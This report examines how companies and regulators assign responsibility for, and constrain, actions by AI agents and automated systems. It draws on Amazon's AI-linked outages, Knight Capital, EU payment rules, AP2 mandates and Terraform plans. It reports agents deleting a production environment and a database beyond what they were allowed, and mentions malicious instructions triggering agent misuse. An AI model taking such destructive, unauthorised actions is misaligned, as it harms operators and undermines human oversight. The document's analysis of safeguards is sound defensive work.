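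This was probably the incident of 2 March, which Business Insider's documents linked partly to Amazon's AI assistant Q. Amazon's description is plausible, but "unrelated" is too strong, because bad advice from an AI tool led to the error. Still, the engineer made the change, so a log entry in the engineer's name would have been correct. A separate identity for the agent would have added nothing to that entry, because the agent only gave advice. To reconstruct what happened, a reviewer would need to know why the engineer thought the change was safe and which page led them to think so.

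According to the documents, the outage on 5 March happened because someone deployed a production change without going through the formal documentation and approval process.

### What a second reviewer adds, and what it costs

Amazon responded to both episodes with more human review. After the December episode, it made peer review mandatory for production access. In March, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, announced "controlled friction" for about 335 critical systems that directly affect shoppers. For 90 days, engineers who changed these systems had to document the change in an internal approval tool, pass automated reliability checks and get two people to review their work.

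The press also reported a narrower rule. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* repeats the Financial Times's account that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Amazon denied this to the trade magazine Canadian Occupational Safety (*Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*). The denial and the documents can both be right, since the 90-day controls seem to apply to critical systems no matter who or what wrote the change. Basing the rule on the system is better because a reviewer can tell which system a change affects more reliably than how much an AI tool contributed to it.

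Review by a second person would probably have helped most in December. An engineer who hasn't spent the afternoon on the fault is likely to ask whether the environment is live when they read "delete and recreate the environment". This works only if the reviewer sees the deletion itself. Amazon promised peer review of production *access*, and The Stack noted that it did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. A colleague who agrees that Dana may work in production today has not reviewed what her agent does there an hour later.

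Review is less effective at catching errors that come from the outdated wiki, because reviewers who consult the same page will find that the advice matches it. To catch the mistake, a reviewer has to know the system well enough to doubt the page. The problem on 5 March was different, because the change bypassed an existing formal process. Adding reviewers to such a process does little unless the deployment system also blocks changes that lack the required approvals.

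Suppose each of the 335 systems has ten changes a week, and each reviewer spends half an hour on a change. Having two reviewers per change would take 3,350 hours a week, the work of about 84 full-time engineers. That may be worthwhile if it prevents another outage on the scale of 5 March, but the hours come mostly from people who know the critical systems well. Quinn complains that mandatory review needs the same people Amazon has been laying off. Amazon had cut more than 30,000 jobs since October 2025, and one longstanding employee told the Financial Times that the workload felt "untenable".

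Brandwine doubts that constant approval works. People who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, he said, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". (The section on permission prompts discusses how well people judge such requests.) His view does not necessarily conflict with the March controls, because two colleagues examining a change to the checkout system are not approving hundreds of requests a day. Treadwell also called the controls temporary and promised more durable safeguards, some based on fixed rules and some on agents. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon has a commercial interest in fewer human checks, since the checks slow down the agents it sells.

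### What the law assumes

The law on whether a company can disown what its software does is fairly simple. In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no binding force until a country enacts it. It covers the use of automated systems to form or perform contracts, including systems whose output varies, so it would apply more readily to a purchasing agent than to an engineer's repair of Cost Explorer.

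Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. If they haven't, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person can't avoid this merely because the outcome was unexpected. The official guide published with the text (UNCITRAL, 2025) describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality. A court may identify the user by considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The user doesn't need to have known about the specific action.

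Suppose a shop's AI sales agent offers an 80-dollar kettle for 80 cents. The offer is attributed to the shop, but an optional Article 8 would stop a buyer from relying on it if the shop could not reasonably have expected the offer and the buyer knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it. Attributing the offer to the shop does not settle liability, which Article 7 expressly leaves to other law. Article 7 also leaves open any claim the shop may have against the company that supplied the agent. Since national laws will take time, UNCITRAL is also working on standard contract terms for automated contracting, in a joint project described in the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

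A Canadian case, Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), reached a similar result under ordinary law. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's website chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow that, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

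The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also concerns wrong information, not an action the software carried out. But it would be surprising if a company that is responsible for its chatbot's advice could deny responsibility for a refund its agent had paid.

### Who inside the company

To decide Moffatt's claim, the tribunal had to determine whether Air Canada owed him money. It had no reason to ask which employee had approved the chatbot or failed to check its answers against the fare policy. UNCITRAL's rules also do not address individual employees' responsibility. The guide notes that a person using a system may be acting on behalf of someone else, and leaves that relationship to the law of agency, which determines when one person's acts bind another. An engineer at work normally acts on behalf of their employer. A customer who lost money because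 of the December interruption would therefore seek compensation from AWS, whatever Kiro or the engineer had done.

Several people inside AWS could have prevented the deletion. The engineer chose to use Kiro, and either the engineer or someone else configured the role. Others decided that AI tools should inherit their operators' permissions, or that these changes could go ahead without a second person's approval. Kiro's developers, also at Amazon, decided how easily a user could turn off its requests for authorisation. "User error" covers the engineer and perhaps whoever configured the role. Amazon's repair was mandatory review for everyone with production access, which suggests that the company saw a wider problem.

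Amazon's teams use an internal procedure called Correction of Error to examine what went wrong. The Financial Times reported that there is an internal review of the December incident. Amazon has published its conclusion but not the evidence, so outsiders can't tell who authorised what, or who was in charge of restoring the service during those 13 hours.

Brandwine's rule, which he calls "accountability end to end", is that if his agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, "that's still my responsibility". Under this rule, each agent has a responsible person before anything goes wrong. Some financial regulators go further and require trading firms to record who is in charge of each algorithm. But the person who starts an agent can fairly be held responsible only for risks they could have known about. AWS itself says the engineer's role in December had broader permissions than expected,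 so someone should also have been responsible for that role.

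## Algorithmic trading after Knight Capital

Securities firms let software act on its own, at high speed and with large sums, long before anyone gave AI agents access credentials. Most professional trading now uses algorithms, programs that set at least one part of an order, such as its timing, price or size. The United States and the European Union legally require much of what the guidance for AI agents only recommends. The standard example of what those laws are meant to prevent is the failure at Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm that lost more than 460 million dollars after 45 minutes of unintended trading on 1 August 2012. The software at fault did not use an AI model to choose trades.

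### The server that missed an update

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the facts in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Some of its trading went through a router called SMARS, which split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges.

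In July 2012 Knight was preparing SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The new code also reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again, so nobody noticed that it could no longer stop sending orders.

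Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented what followed.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. SMARS turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders, resulting in about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have in 74 others.

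Knight received a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The same botched installation caused these emails, although they concerned different orders, which were intended for trading before the opening. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them later to find the fault.

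Knight also had no procedure for responding to such an incident, so its technology team searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse because those servers also still contained Power Peg, which incoming orders then activated there too. The SEC found that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

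### Limits in the wrong place

Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached SMARS. None compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders were complete, but did not pass this on to SMARS. A company leaves the same gap if it checks what users ask of an agent but not the tool calls the agent then makes.

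The unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any program that could block orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring tool, but the tool didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. In effect, the limit was a rule that staff had to remember and enforce themselves, similar to the written instruction that failed to restrain the agent at PocketOS.

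### What the US rule requires, and who signs

Knight was already subject to a rule against this kind of accident, Rule 15c3-5 (the market access rule), which the SEC adopted in November 2010. In its order, the SEC put Knight's loss at over $460 million. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), a paper on controls for AI trading agents, incorrectly presents the rule as a response to events that included Knight's failure and understates the loss as $440 million.

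The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) covers brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Before an order is sent, the broker's controls must block it if it would take the customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. These thresholds apply to the total across orders, so many small orders can exceed them just as one large order can. The controls must also block orders that exceed reasonable limits on price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these financial controls.

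The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year. According to the SEC's compliance guide, its chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure. By mistake, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and the SEC counted this as a violation. A more serious flaw was that Knight's initial assessment, one of the reviews behind the certificate, mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what SMARS could do if it malfunctioned. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk had mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether others could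 send erroneous orders.

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 percent of the loss, so the risk of such a loss already gave firms a much stronger financial reason to install the controls. The rule is probably useful mainly because it lets examiners demand to see the controls before anything goes wrong.

Firms still make basic mistakes, according to the *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. Some firms exempt certain types of order from their checks, set unreasonable thresholds, or raise a limit for the day without ensuring that it returns to normal. FINRA recommends that firms test whether "hard" blocks stop orders. For "soft" blocks, which staff can release, it recommends that staff record their reasons for releasing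 them and that a supervisor review those reasons separately.

### The European rules

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets more detailed requirements for investment firms that trade by algorithm. A firm must set out clear lines of accountability for approving, deploying and updating its algorithms. A person designated by senior management must authorise each deployment or substantial update. The firm must also record every material change to the software, including what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

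The firm must test algorithms in an environment separate from live trading. Before deployment, it sets limits on the number of securities and trading venues, the price, value and number of orders, and the positions the algorithm may build up. Once trading starts, automatic controls check every order against limits on price, value and volume, and cap the number of messages sent to a venue.

A throttle on repeated execution is the control that best fits Knight's failure. After a set number of repetitions, the trading system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The regulation also requires real-time alerts to the trader in charge and an independent risk function within five seconds. At Knight's speed, such an alert helps only if something else has already stopped the orders. Knight averaged about 1,500 trades a second, so some 7,000 trades would have gone through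 by the time an alert arrived after five seconds, before anyone had read it.

If a firm still wants to submit an order that its controls have blocked, it may do so only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the exception and a designated individual must authorise it. (The section on approvals tied to one exact action describes a similar restriction for payments.)

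Firms must also have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders. To use it selectively, they must know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. A kill function would have cancelled Knight's outstanding orders but not reversed any of its 4 million completed trades. The regulation therefore also requires a plan for managing leftover orders and positions, and a way to shut the algorithm down without causing disorder in the market. Software agents also need separate ways to stop actions and repair their effects, as the section on retries, undo and repair explains.

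Every year, the firm assesses its own algorithms, governance and continuity plans. The risk function writes a validation report, internal audit examines it if the firm has such a department, and senior management approves it. The firm must repair any deficiencies the report identifies. It must also test that its systems can cope with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Unlike the US rule, the regulation doesn't require the chief executive to sign a certificate.

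Binding rules have not produced uniform practice. After a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators examined firms' pre-trade controls. In a supervisory briefing, ESMA (2026) reported that most firms had such controls, but that their implementation and governance were "often divergent and not always robust".

### One order through the reporting fields

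European firms also report their trades to regulators. Field 57 of each report identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reproduces the rule for this field, Article 8 of a companion regulation, 2017/590, in *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm that decided how to carry out the trade, for example by choosing the exchange. Article 9 of the same regulation covers this field and is available as Better Regulation's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction*.

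Suppose a firm's portfolio program decides to buy 10,000 shares in a brewery with the firm's own money, and a separate execution program chooses the exchange and the timing. The report identifies the buyer by the firm's legal entity code and gives the trading capacity as `DEAL`, which means the firm is trading on its own account. Field 57 contains the portfolio program's code and field 59 the execution program's. If others had made these decisions, the fields would change as follows.

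| Who decides to buy | Who decides how to execute | Field 57 | Field 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's portfolio program | The firm's execution program | Portfolio program's code | Execution program's code |
| A trader at the firm | The firm's execution program | Trader's identifier | Execution program's code |
| A client | The firm's execution program | Empty | Execution program's code |
| A client | The same client, who specifies the details | Empty | `NORE` |

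The last row follows reporting guidelines, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Execution within the firm field*, that require an entry in field 59 for every transaction, even when nobody at the firm made the decision. If two traders jointly decide to buy, the firm must determine which of them has primary responsibility. The guidelines therefore require the firm to make a kind of choice that OpenAI's white paper left open, at least among its own staff.

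In the first row, neither field names a person. A regulator who wants a name has to take the program's code to the firm and ask who authorised its deployment, who approved the last change and which trader is in charge of it. The firm must be able to answer, because the other regulation requires it to assign those roles and record changes. A log entry for "refund-agent-7" would be much more useful if the shop had to keep similar records.

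A trade report also omits orders that never lead to a trade. Firms that trade at high frequency therefore keep order records. FCA's *Content and format of order records as referred to in Article 28* gives the format, which includes a code for the same investment decision. Without these records, a regulator would struggle to investigate a trader who places large orders to mislead others and then cancels them.

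### What regulators said about AI

Neither ESMA nor FINRA exempts AI from these rules. FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral and warns that agents may act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority". It suggests firms consider how to track agents' actions, where to put human oversight and how to restrict what agents do. For generative AI more broadly, it suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording the model version used, none of which appears in fields 57 and 59.

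ESMA is more specific, though its briefing is not binding. It acknowledges that neither the EU regulation nor the directive behind it addresses AI specifically, and explains how the existing requirements apply. They still apply when a trader approves each order if a program has already set the price, size or timing. A firm that buys an algorithm from another company remains fully responsible for it, and should be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

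ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which firms should consider testing again. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. According to ESMA, some firms already use AI, including generative AI, to produce trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders. This is the same arrangement as an agent behind an enforcement point. Firms should set their limits for the full range of possible signals, including those from non-deterministic systems.

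Some of ESMA's advice reads like a response to Knight, though it applies to any algorithm. ESMA advises firms to compare the cumulative total of child orders with the parent order, to catch possible loops. It also says traders should not be able to get around a hard block by changing its parameters or slicing a blocked order into smaller ones. Preventing such workarounds matters for AI agents too, given the goal-seeking that Amazon's Eric Brandwine described.

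ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. That will be difficult with language models, because their own explanations are weak evidence of how they reached a decision. Cyprus Mail's *EU financial regulator targets AI and tokenisation in new supervision drive* (2026) reports that firms' use of AI is an initial focus of a new ESMA supervisory priority, so supervisors will probably insist on these explanations.

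### How far the model carries over

An order has a few fields, such as the security, the quantity, the price and whether to buy or sell. A firm can value its orders in dollars and add them up, so a cap of $10 million covers combinations of orders that nobody foresaw. An AI agent's actions, such as deleting disks, sending emails and changing permissions, have no common unit. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent safety, notes that a single malicious instruction to an office agent can trigger mass emails, data deletion or the misuse of credentials.

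Refunds are similar enough to orders that most of the model applies. Besides capping the amounts, the shop could reject duplicates and switch the agent off after an unusual number of refunds until a named person turns it back on. Limiting the number of actions is much less useful for deletions. If Railway had allowed each customer only one deletion of a production volume per day, PocketOS would still have lost its database, because a single deletion destroyed it. A limit on deletions has to depend on what is being deleted, and someone has to label the targets correctly first.

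Trading firms also have a natural place to check orders, because every order must pass through a broker's connection to reach the exchange. A coding agent may have a dozen routes to the same database, including a forgotten access token in a file. The company would have to close or guard every route before it could claim that its limits covered the agent's actions.

*Type-Checked Compliance* proposes going beyond testing to prove mathematically that erroneous orders can't reach the market. This would be valuable for rules that people can state exactly. But proving that a program enforces a threshold doesn't show that the threshold is sensible, and FINRA still finds firms whose thresholds aren't. Some harm also occurs without any limit being breached. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes research in which trading programs that learn by trial and error kept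 profits above competitive levels without any agreement or instruction to cooperate. Rules that check one order at a time can't detect this. It is a more extreme version of the problem with OpenAI's invoice agent, whose subscription renewal passed every check.

The organisational duties carry over best to AI agents because they don't depend on the kind of action being taken. Any company could name the person who authorises an agent's deployment, record who approved each change, have a second person check it, and decide who may restart the agent after a shutdown. But it probably could not meet the EU's requirement that testing ensure an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", which is already demanding for a program that only buys and sells shares. Nobody can list all the actions a general agent might take, so approval at deployment gives much less assurance about what it will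 do, and more of the protection has to come from checking each action as it happens.

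## Approvals tied to one exact action

If a European trading firm wants to submit an order that its own controls have blocked, someone has to approve that specific trade. Similarly, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a customer who approves an online payment normally approves one amount to one payee. Companies that design payments by AI agents have extended this idea so that approval also covers the contents of the purchase, and engineers approve infrastructure changes in a similar way.

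### An 80-euro approval and an 82-euro charge

Unless an exemption applies, an online payment in the EU requires strong customer authentication. The payer proves their identity with at least two kinds of evidence: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. This produces an authentication code that the payment company may accept only once. Article 5 also requires dynamic linking, which means that the payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and any change to either invalidates the code.

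Suppose Maria orders a kettle for 80 euros. Her bank's app shows the amount and the shop's name, she approves with her phone and fingerprint, and the bank generates a code for that amount and shop. The shop then adds 2 euros for packaging and asks for 82. The code doesn't match the new amount, so the bank can't accept it, even though Maria would probably have agreed to the extra 2 euros. Either the shop goes back to 80 euros or Maria approves 82.

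The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, answers questions about these rules. Its *Dynamic linking* addresses a harder case from the European Banking Federation, which represents banks. A customer approves 80 euros for groceries online, but the price can change at four in the morning, when the supermarket's staff weigh the vegetables and replace out-of-stock items. The federation argued that asking the customer to approve again would delay orders without making anyone safer. The EBA did not accept this argument and said that if the amount is known in advance, the final amount must be identical. If it isn't known, a customer paying by card approves a maximum. The bank can let a lower charge through, but it must authenticate the customer again or decline the payment if the charge is higher.

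A supermarket that expects small changes can therefore ask at the start for approval to charge up to 90 euros. The limit is still firm, but the supermarket can charge any whole number of cents up to it, so the approval covers 9,000 possible charges instead of one.

Article 5 also doesn't require the code to cover what Maria is buying, so the code would still be valid if the shop sent her a different item at the same price. A company paying wages can approve the whole batch with one code, which must be specific to the total and to the payees. As worded, the rule doesn't require the code to cover each person's share, so two employees' wages could apparently be swapped without invalidating it.

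### What the next EU law keeps

The planned Payment Services Regulation keeps dynamic linking. The Council of the EU's April compromise text (2026) still requires authentication that links a remote payment to "a specific amount and a specific payee". The Council adopted its formal position on 29 October, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so the 2018 rule remains in use until at least late 2028.

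The details could still change, because the rule that invalidates the code after any change comes from the Commission's technical standards, and the EBA has to draft new ones within a year of the regulation's entry into force. The April text also exempts some recurring bank transfers. The payer authenticates once, when approving an agreement that sets out when the amounts may vary, and the bank then pays at the payee's request without asking the payer again.

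### What the customer, the agent and the shop sign

The law firm Osborne Clarke says in *Agentic Payments* (2026) that the EU has no separate regime for payments that AI agents initiate, so the existing authentication rules apply.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a technical standard for such payments. Google released version 0.2 when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would draw on AP2 and a proposal from Mastercard for its own specifications. It is still working on them, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*. No law requires anyone to use AP2.

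AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is built on mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may do. A Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy the items, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Either can be "closed", covering one final purchase, or "open", setting conditions for a later one. According to the documentation for FARIGATE, a product that checks mandates, articles about version 0.1 use other names, including Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate.

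If Maria is present when her agent buys the kettle, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The shop sends the agent a signed checkout containing the final terms of the purchase.
2. The agent prepares a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data and that changes when the data change.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen run by conventional software and never by a language model, shows Maria the purchase and the payment. She signs both mandates.
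4. The credential provider, the company that supplies her means of payment, checks the Payment Mandate and gives the agent a payment credential for this purchase.
5. The shop compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it created, and its payment processor checks that the credential fits that checkout.

If Maria will be away, she signs open mandates in advance. They contain her conditions and the agent's public key, which others use to check the agent's signature. The agent later chooses a kettle and signs the closed mandates itself.

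| | Maria is present | Maria is away |
|---|---|---|
| Maria signs | The final purchase and payment | Her conditions and the agent's key |
| The agent signs | Neither mandate | The final purchase and payment |
| The shop signs | The checkout | The checkout |
| The shop verifies | The signature, and that the hash matches its checkout | The same, and that the checkout meets Maria's conditions |
| The credential provider verifies | The Payment Mandate's signature | The same, and that the payment meets Maria's conditions |

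If the shop raises the price to 82 euros or substitutes a toaster after Maria has signed, the new checkout has a different hash and her mandate no longer matches it. The shop can't deny its original offer either, because it signed the checkout. *AP2 Mandates*, part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) shopping standard, requires the Checkout Mandate to include the whole checkout with the shop's signature, so the mandate's signature also covers the shop's signed checkout.

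AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. All verification must therefore run in deterministic code, even at a shop that uses a language model to talk to customers' agents. But the specification says that when the customer is present, an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job. AP2 is therefore most useful when the customer is away, although approvals are least exact in that case.

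### A saved Terraform plan

HashiCorp's Terraform creates, changes and deletes infrastructure. Engineers describe what they want, such as three servers and a database. Terraform compares this description with its "state", a stored record of what existed when the record was last updated, and produces a plan that lists each resource it would create, change or delete. HashiCorp's tutorial shows how to save the plan to a file, review it, and apply the same file later.

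Engineers who review a Terraform plan but don't apply the saved plan file may get different changes from the ones they reviewed. *Terraform apply when external change happens* (2021) explains that a plain `terraform apply` checks the infrastructure again, makes a new plan and asks for approval. With the option `-auto-approve`, it skips the approval step. If an engineer reviews a plan in the morning and an agent runs `terraform apply -auto-approve` in the afternoon, Terraform may make changes the engineer never reviewed. With the saved file, Terraform attempts the reviewed changes or stops with an error.

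One cause of such an error is a change in the recorded state. On HashiCorp's forum, apparentlymart explains in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* that each version of the state has a "lineage", which identifies the series it belongs to, and a "serial", a number that rises with each new version. The plan file stores both, and Terraform applies the plan only if they exactly match those of the latest state. If the plan was based on version 41 and a colleague's change has since produced version 42, Terraform reports that the plan is stale. It also rejects a plan made for a different series, so a plan based on staging's state won't run against a separate state for production.

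The check is strict because a plan can become dangerous even if its text stays the same. Suppose a plan deletes the older of two databases because the newer one has replaced it. If a colleague has since deleted the newer one, the same step destroys the only copy. Terraform doesn't check whether a change matters, so even an unrelated edit recorded in the same state forces the team to make and review a new plan. This adds work, but the rule is simple and easy to test. A failed run can also leave a plan unusable. In *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user found that the plan was stale while Terraform was still applying it and remained stale after the run failed.

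However, Terraform compares the plan with its record, not with the infrastructure itself. If someone changes a server by hand in the cloud provider's web portal, the record and its serial stay the same. The saved plan then passes the check even though it is based on outdated information.

A plan can also be incomplete. HashiCorp's example marks a resource's identifier as "known after apply" because the identifier doesn't exist yet. Terraform also reads some data only while applying the plan. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* shows a plan that listed two changes when Terraform made only one. The mismatch was harmless, but the reviewer had approved an update without seeing its final values.

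Settings that Terraform doesn't manage are riskier. Suppose someone has used the provider's portal to set up automatic snapshots of a disk, and the plan changes only who may access the disk. If the provider's API replaces all the disk's settings at once, applying the plan may remove the snapshots, even though they don't appear in the plan.

A saved plan also doesn't prove that anyone reviewed it. Terraform applies a saved plan without asking for confirmation, so an agent with the necessary access could write one and apply it a minute later. The company has to record approvals separately and prevent the agent from applying any plan that lacks one.

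### From an action to a hash

A company can build such an approval for almost any action, whether it is a refund, a deletion or a Terraform plan.

1. A program writes the action in a standard form, with the operation, the target and every parameter.
2. The program computes a hash of that text.
3. The approver signs the hash together with an expiry time and a unique number, so that nobody can use the approval twice.
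4. Just before the action runs, the enforcement point computes the hash again from the real request and compares the two. It also verifies the signature, the expiry time and the unique number, and checks that the preconditions still hold.

The standard form is necessary because two programs can write the same action differently. One may put the amount before the currency and the other after it, which would produce different hashes for the same payment. UCP therefore requires a published method, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which standardizes such choices.

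A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. In practice, nobody can find a second text with the same hash. An approval can therefore be tied to a long action as easily as to a short one. The industry asked the EBA how dynamic linking could work for a batch file with thousands of account numbers. One hash could cover the whole file, including each person's share. The EBA's *Clarification on where the creation of the authentication code with dynamic linking* notes that the EU regulation prescribes no particular technique, so hashing is optional.

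Someone who has only the hash of Maria's checkout could still work out what she bought by hashing likely purchases until one matched. AP2 therefore requires shops to use a signature method that adds randomness, so that identical baskets have different hashes.

The approval protects only what goes into the hash. If Jer Crane had approved a hash of the request that deleted PocketOS's database, his approval would have covered that exact request, but he might not have known what he was approving. The hashed text should therefore include a plain description of the target as well as its identifier. The approver can then read the description, and the enforcement point can check that it is still true when the request arrives.

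### When the facts change after approval

Suppose an agent wants to delete a disk that nobody seems to use.

| Time | Event | Does the request match the approval? | Is the disk unused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent asks to delete the disk "old-reports" | No approval yet | Yes |
| 9:30 | An engineer looks at the disk and approves | Yes | Yes |
| 11:00 | A colleague connects the billing service to the disk in the provider's portal | Yes | No |
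| 11:15 | The agent sends the approved request | Yes | No |

At 11:15 the hash matches and the engineer's signature is valid. If the enforcement point checks nothing else, the billing service loses its disk. A saved Terraform plan could fail the same way, because the colleague's manual change didn't alter the recorded state. The enforcement point has to query the provider at 11:15 to check whether anything is using the disk.

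An approval that expired after an hour would also have prevented this deletion, but only because the colleague connected the service late. If the colleague had connected it at 9:40 and the agent had acted at 9:45, the approval would still have been valid. Short expiry times are worth having because they reduce the risk. AP2 recommends that open mandates last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task. In the grocery case, by contrast, the banks said that the final amount often comes hours or days after approval, and occasionally weeks after.

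Even after a check at 11:15, there is a gap of perhaps a fraction of a second before the deletion when someone else could connect a service to the disk. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The best solution is for the service that carries out the action to check the condition in the same step. For example, the cloud provider could reject any request to delete a disk that is in use. An enforcement point run by the customer can't close the gap alone unless it can lock the disk first.

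### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with the right key approved certain data. It doesn't show that the person understood or even read the data, a problem covered in the section on permission prompts. Mandates and receipts that pass verification are evidence of what the user signed, so AP2 goes too far in stating that they can serve as evidence of what the user "saw". An attacker who controls the display can show a person one action while they approve another. The Commission's regulation therefore requires payment companies to protect the information on the screen as well as the payment data, and AP2 bars language models from the trusted surface for a similar reason.

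AP2 lets a verifier rely on either the user's own credential or a list of trusted agent providers. In the second case, the signature may not be Maria's, and the shop apparently has only the provider's word that she approved.

A person can approve the exact payment they intended and still be defrauded. Mondaq's *Reviewing EU Payments, Crypto-Assets And AI-linked Fraud Trends* summarises a report by the EBA and the European Central Bank, which put payment fraud at about 4.2 billion euros in 2024. Strong authentication substantially reduces fraud, but scams in which victims authorise the payment themselves are among the main causes of loss. In these scams, the amount, payee and code can all match even though the victim has been deceived about why they are paying.

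Under the new Payment Services Regulation, if a fraudster poses as the customer's own bank, the bank must refund the full amount, provided that the customer promptly reports the fraud to the bank and the police. According to The Paypers, this right doesn't extend to romance or investment scams. When this right applies, the customer's approval still shows what they agreed to pay, but it no longer determines who bears the loss.

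### Permission given in advance

In Google's example of a purchase without the customer present, an agent buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. Suppose Maria signs an open mandate for two concert tickets at no more than 100 euros each. The agent buys two seats behind a pillar for 100 euros each. Every verifier accepts the purchase because the signatures are valid and it meets her conditions.

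AP2 lets developers define new kinds of conditions, each with an exact method for evaluating it. Maria could have excluded seats with a restricted view if someone had defined that condition and she had thought to use it. An open mandate is in effect a small policy and has the weaknesses of any policy. The section on fixed checks before tool calls covers those weaknesses.

AP2 also has a rule meant to stop an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases. The agent may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the last one. But this rule only works if the agent follows it, and the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. To enforce the limit reliably, a shop or payment company would have to record which mandates agents have already used.

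Maria's ticket purchase also fits poorly with Article 5, because she knows neither the final amount nor, perhaps, the seller. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*, which covers similar UK rules, describes possible ways around this. The customer might authenticate once and let the agent use the resulting credential for later payments, or put certain shops on a list of trusted payees. In the EU, the customer authenticates when adding a shop to such a list, and the bank may then skip authentication for later payments to it. The EU exemption sets no maximum amount, so an agent allowed to pay a trusted shop can pay it any sum unless the customer or the bank adds a cap.

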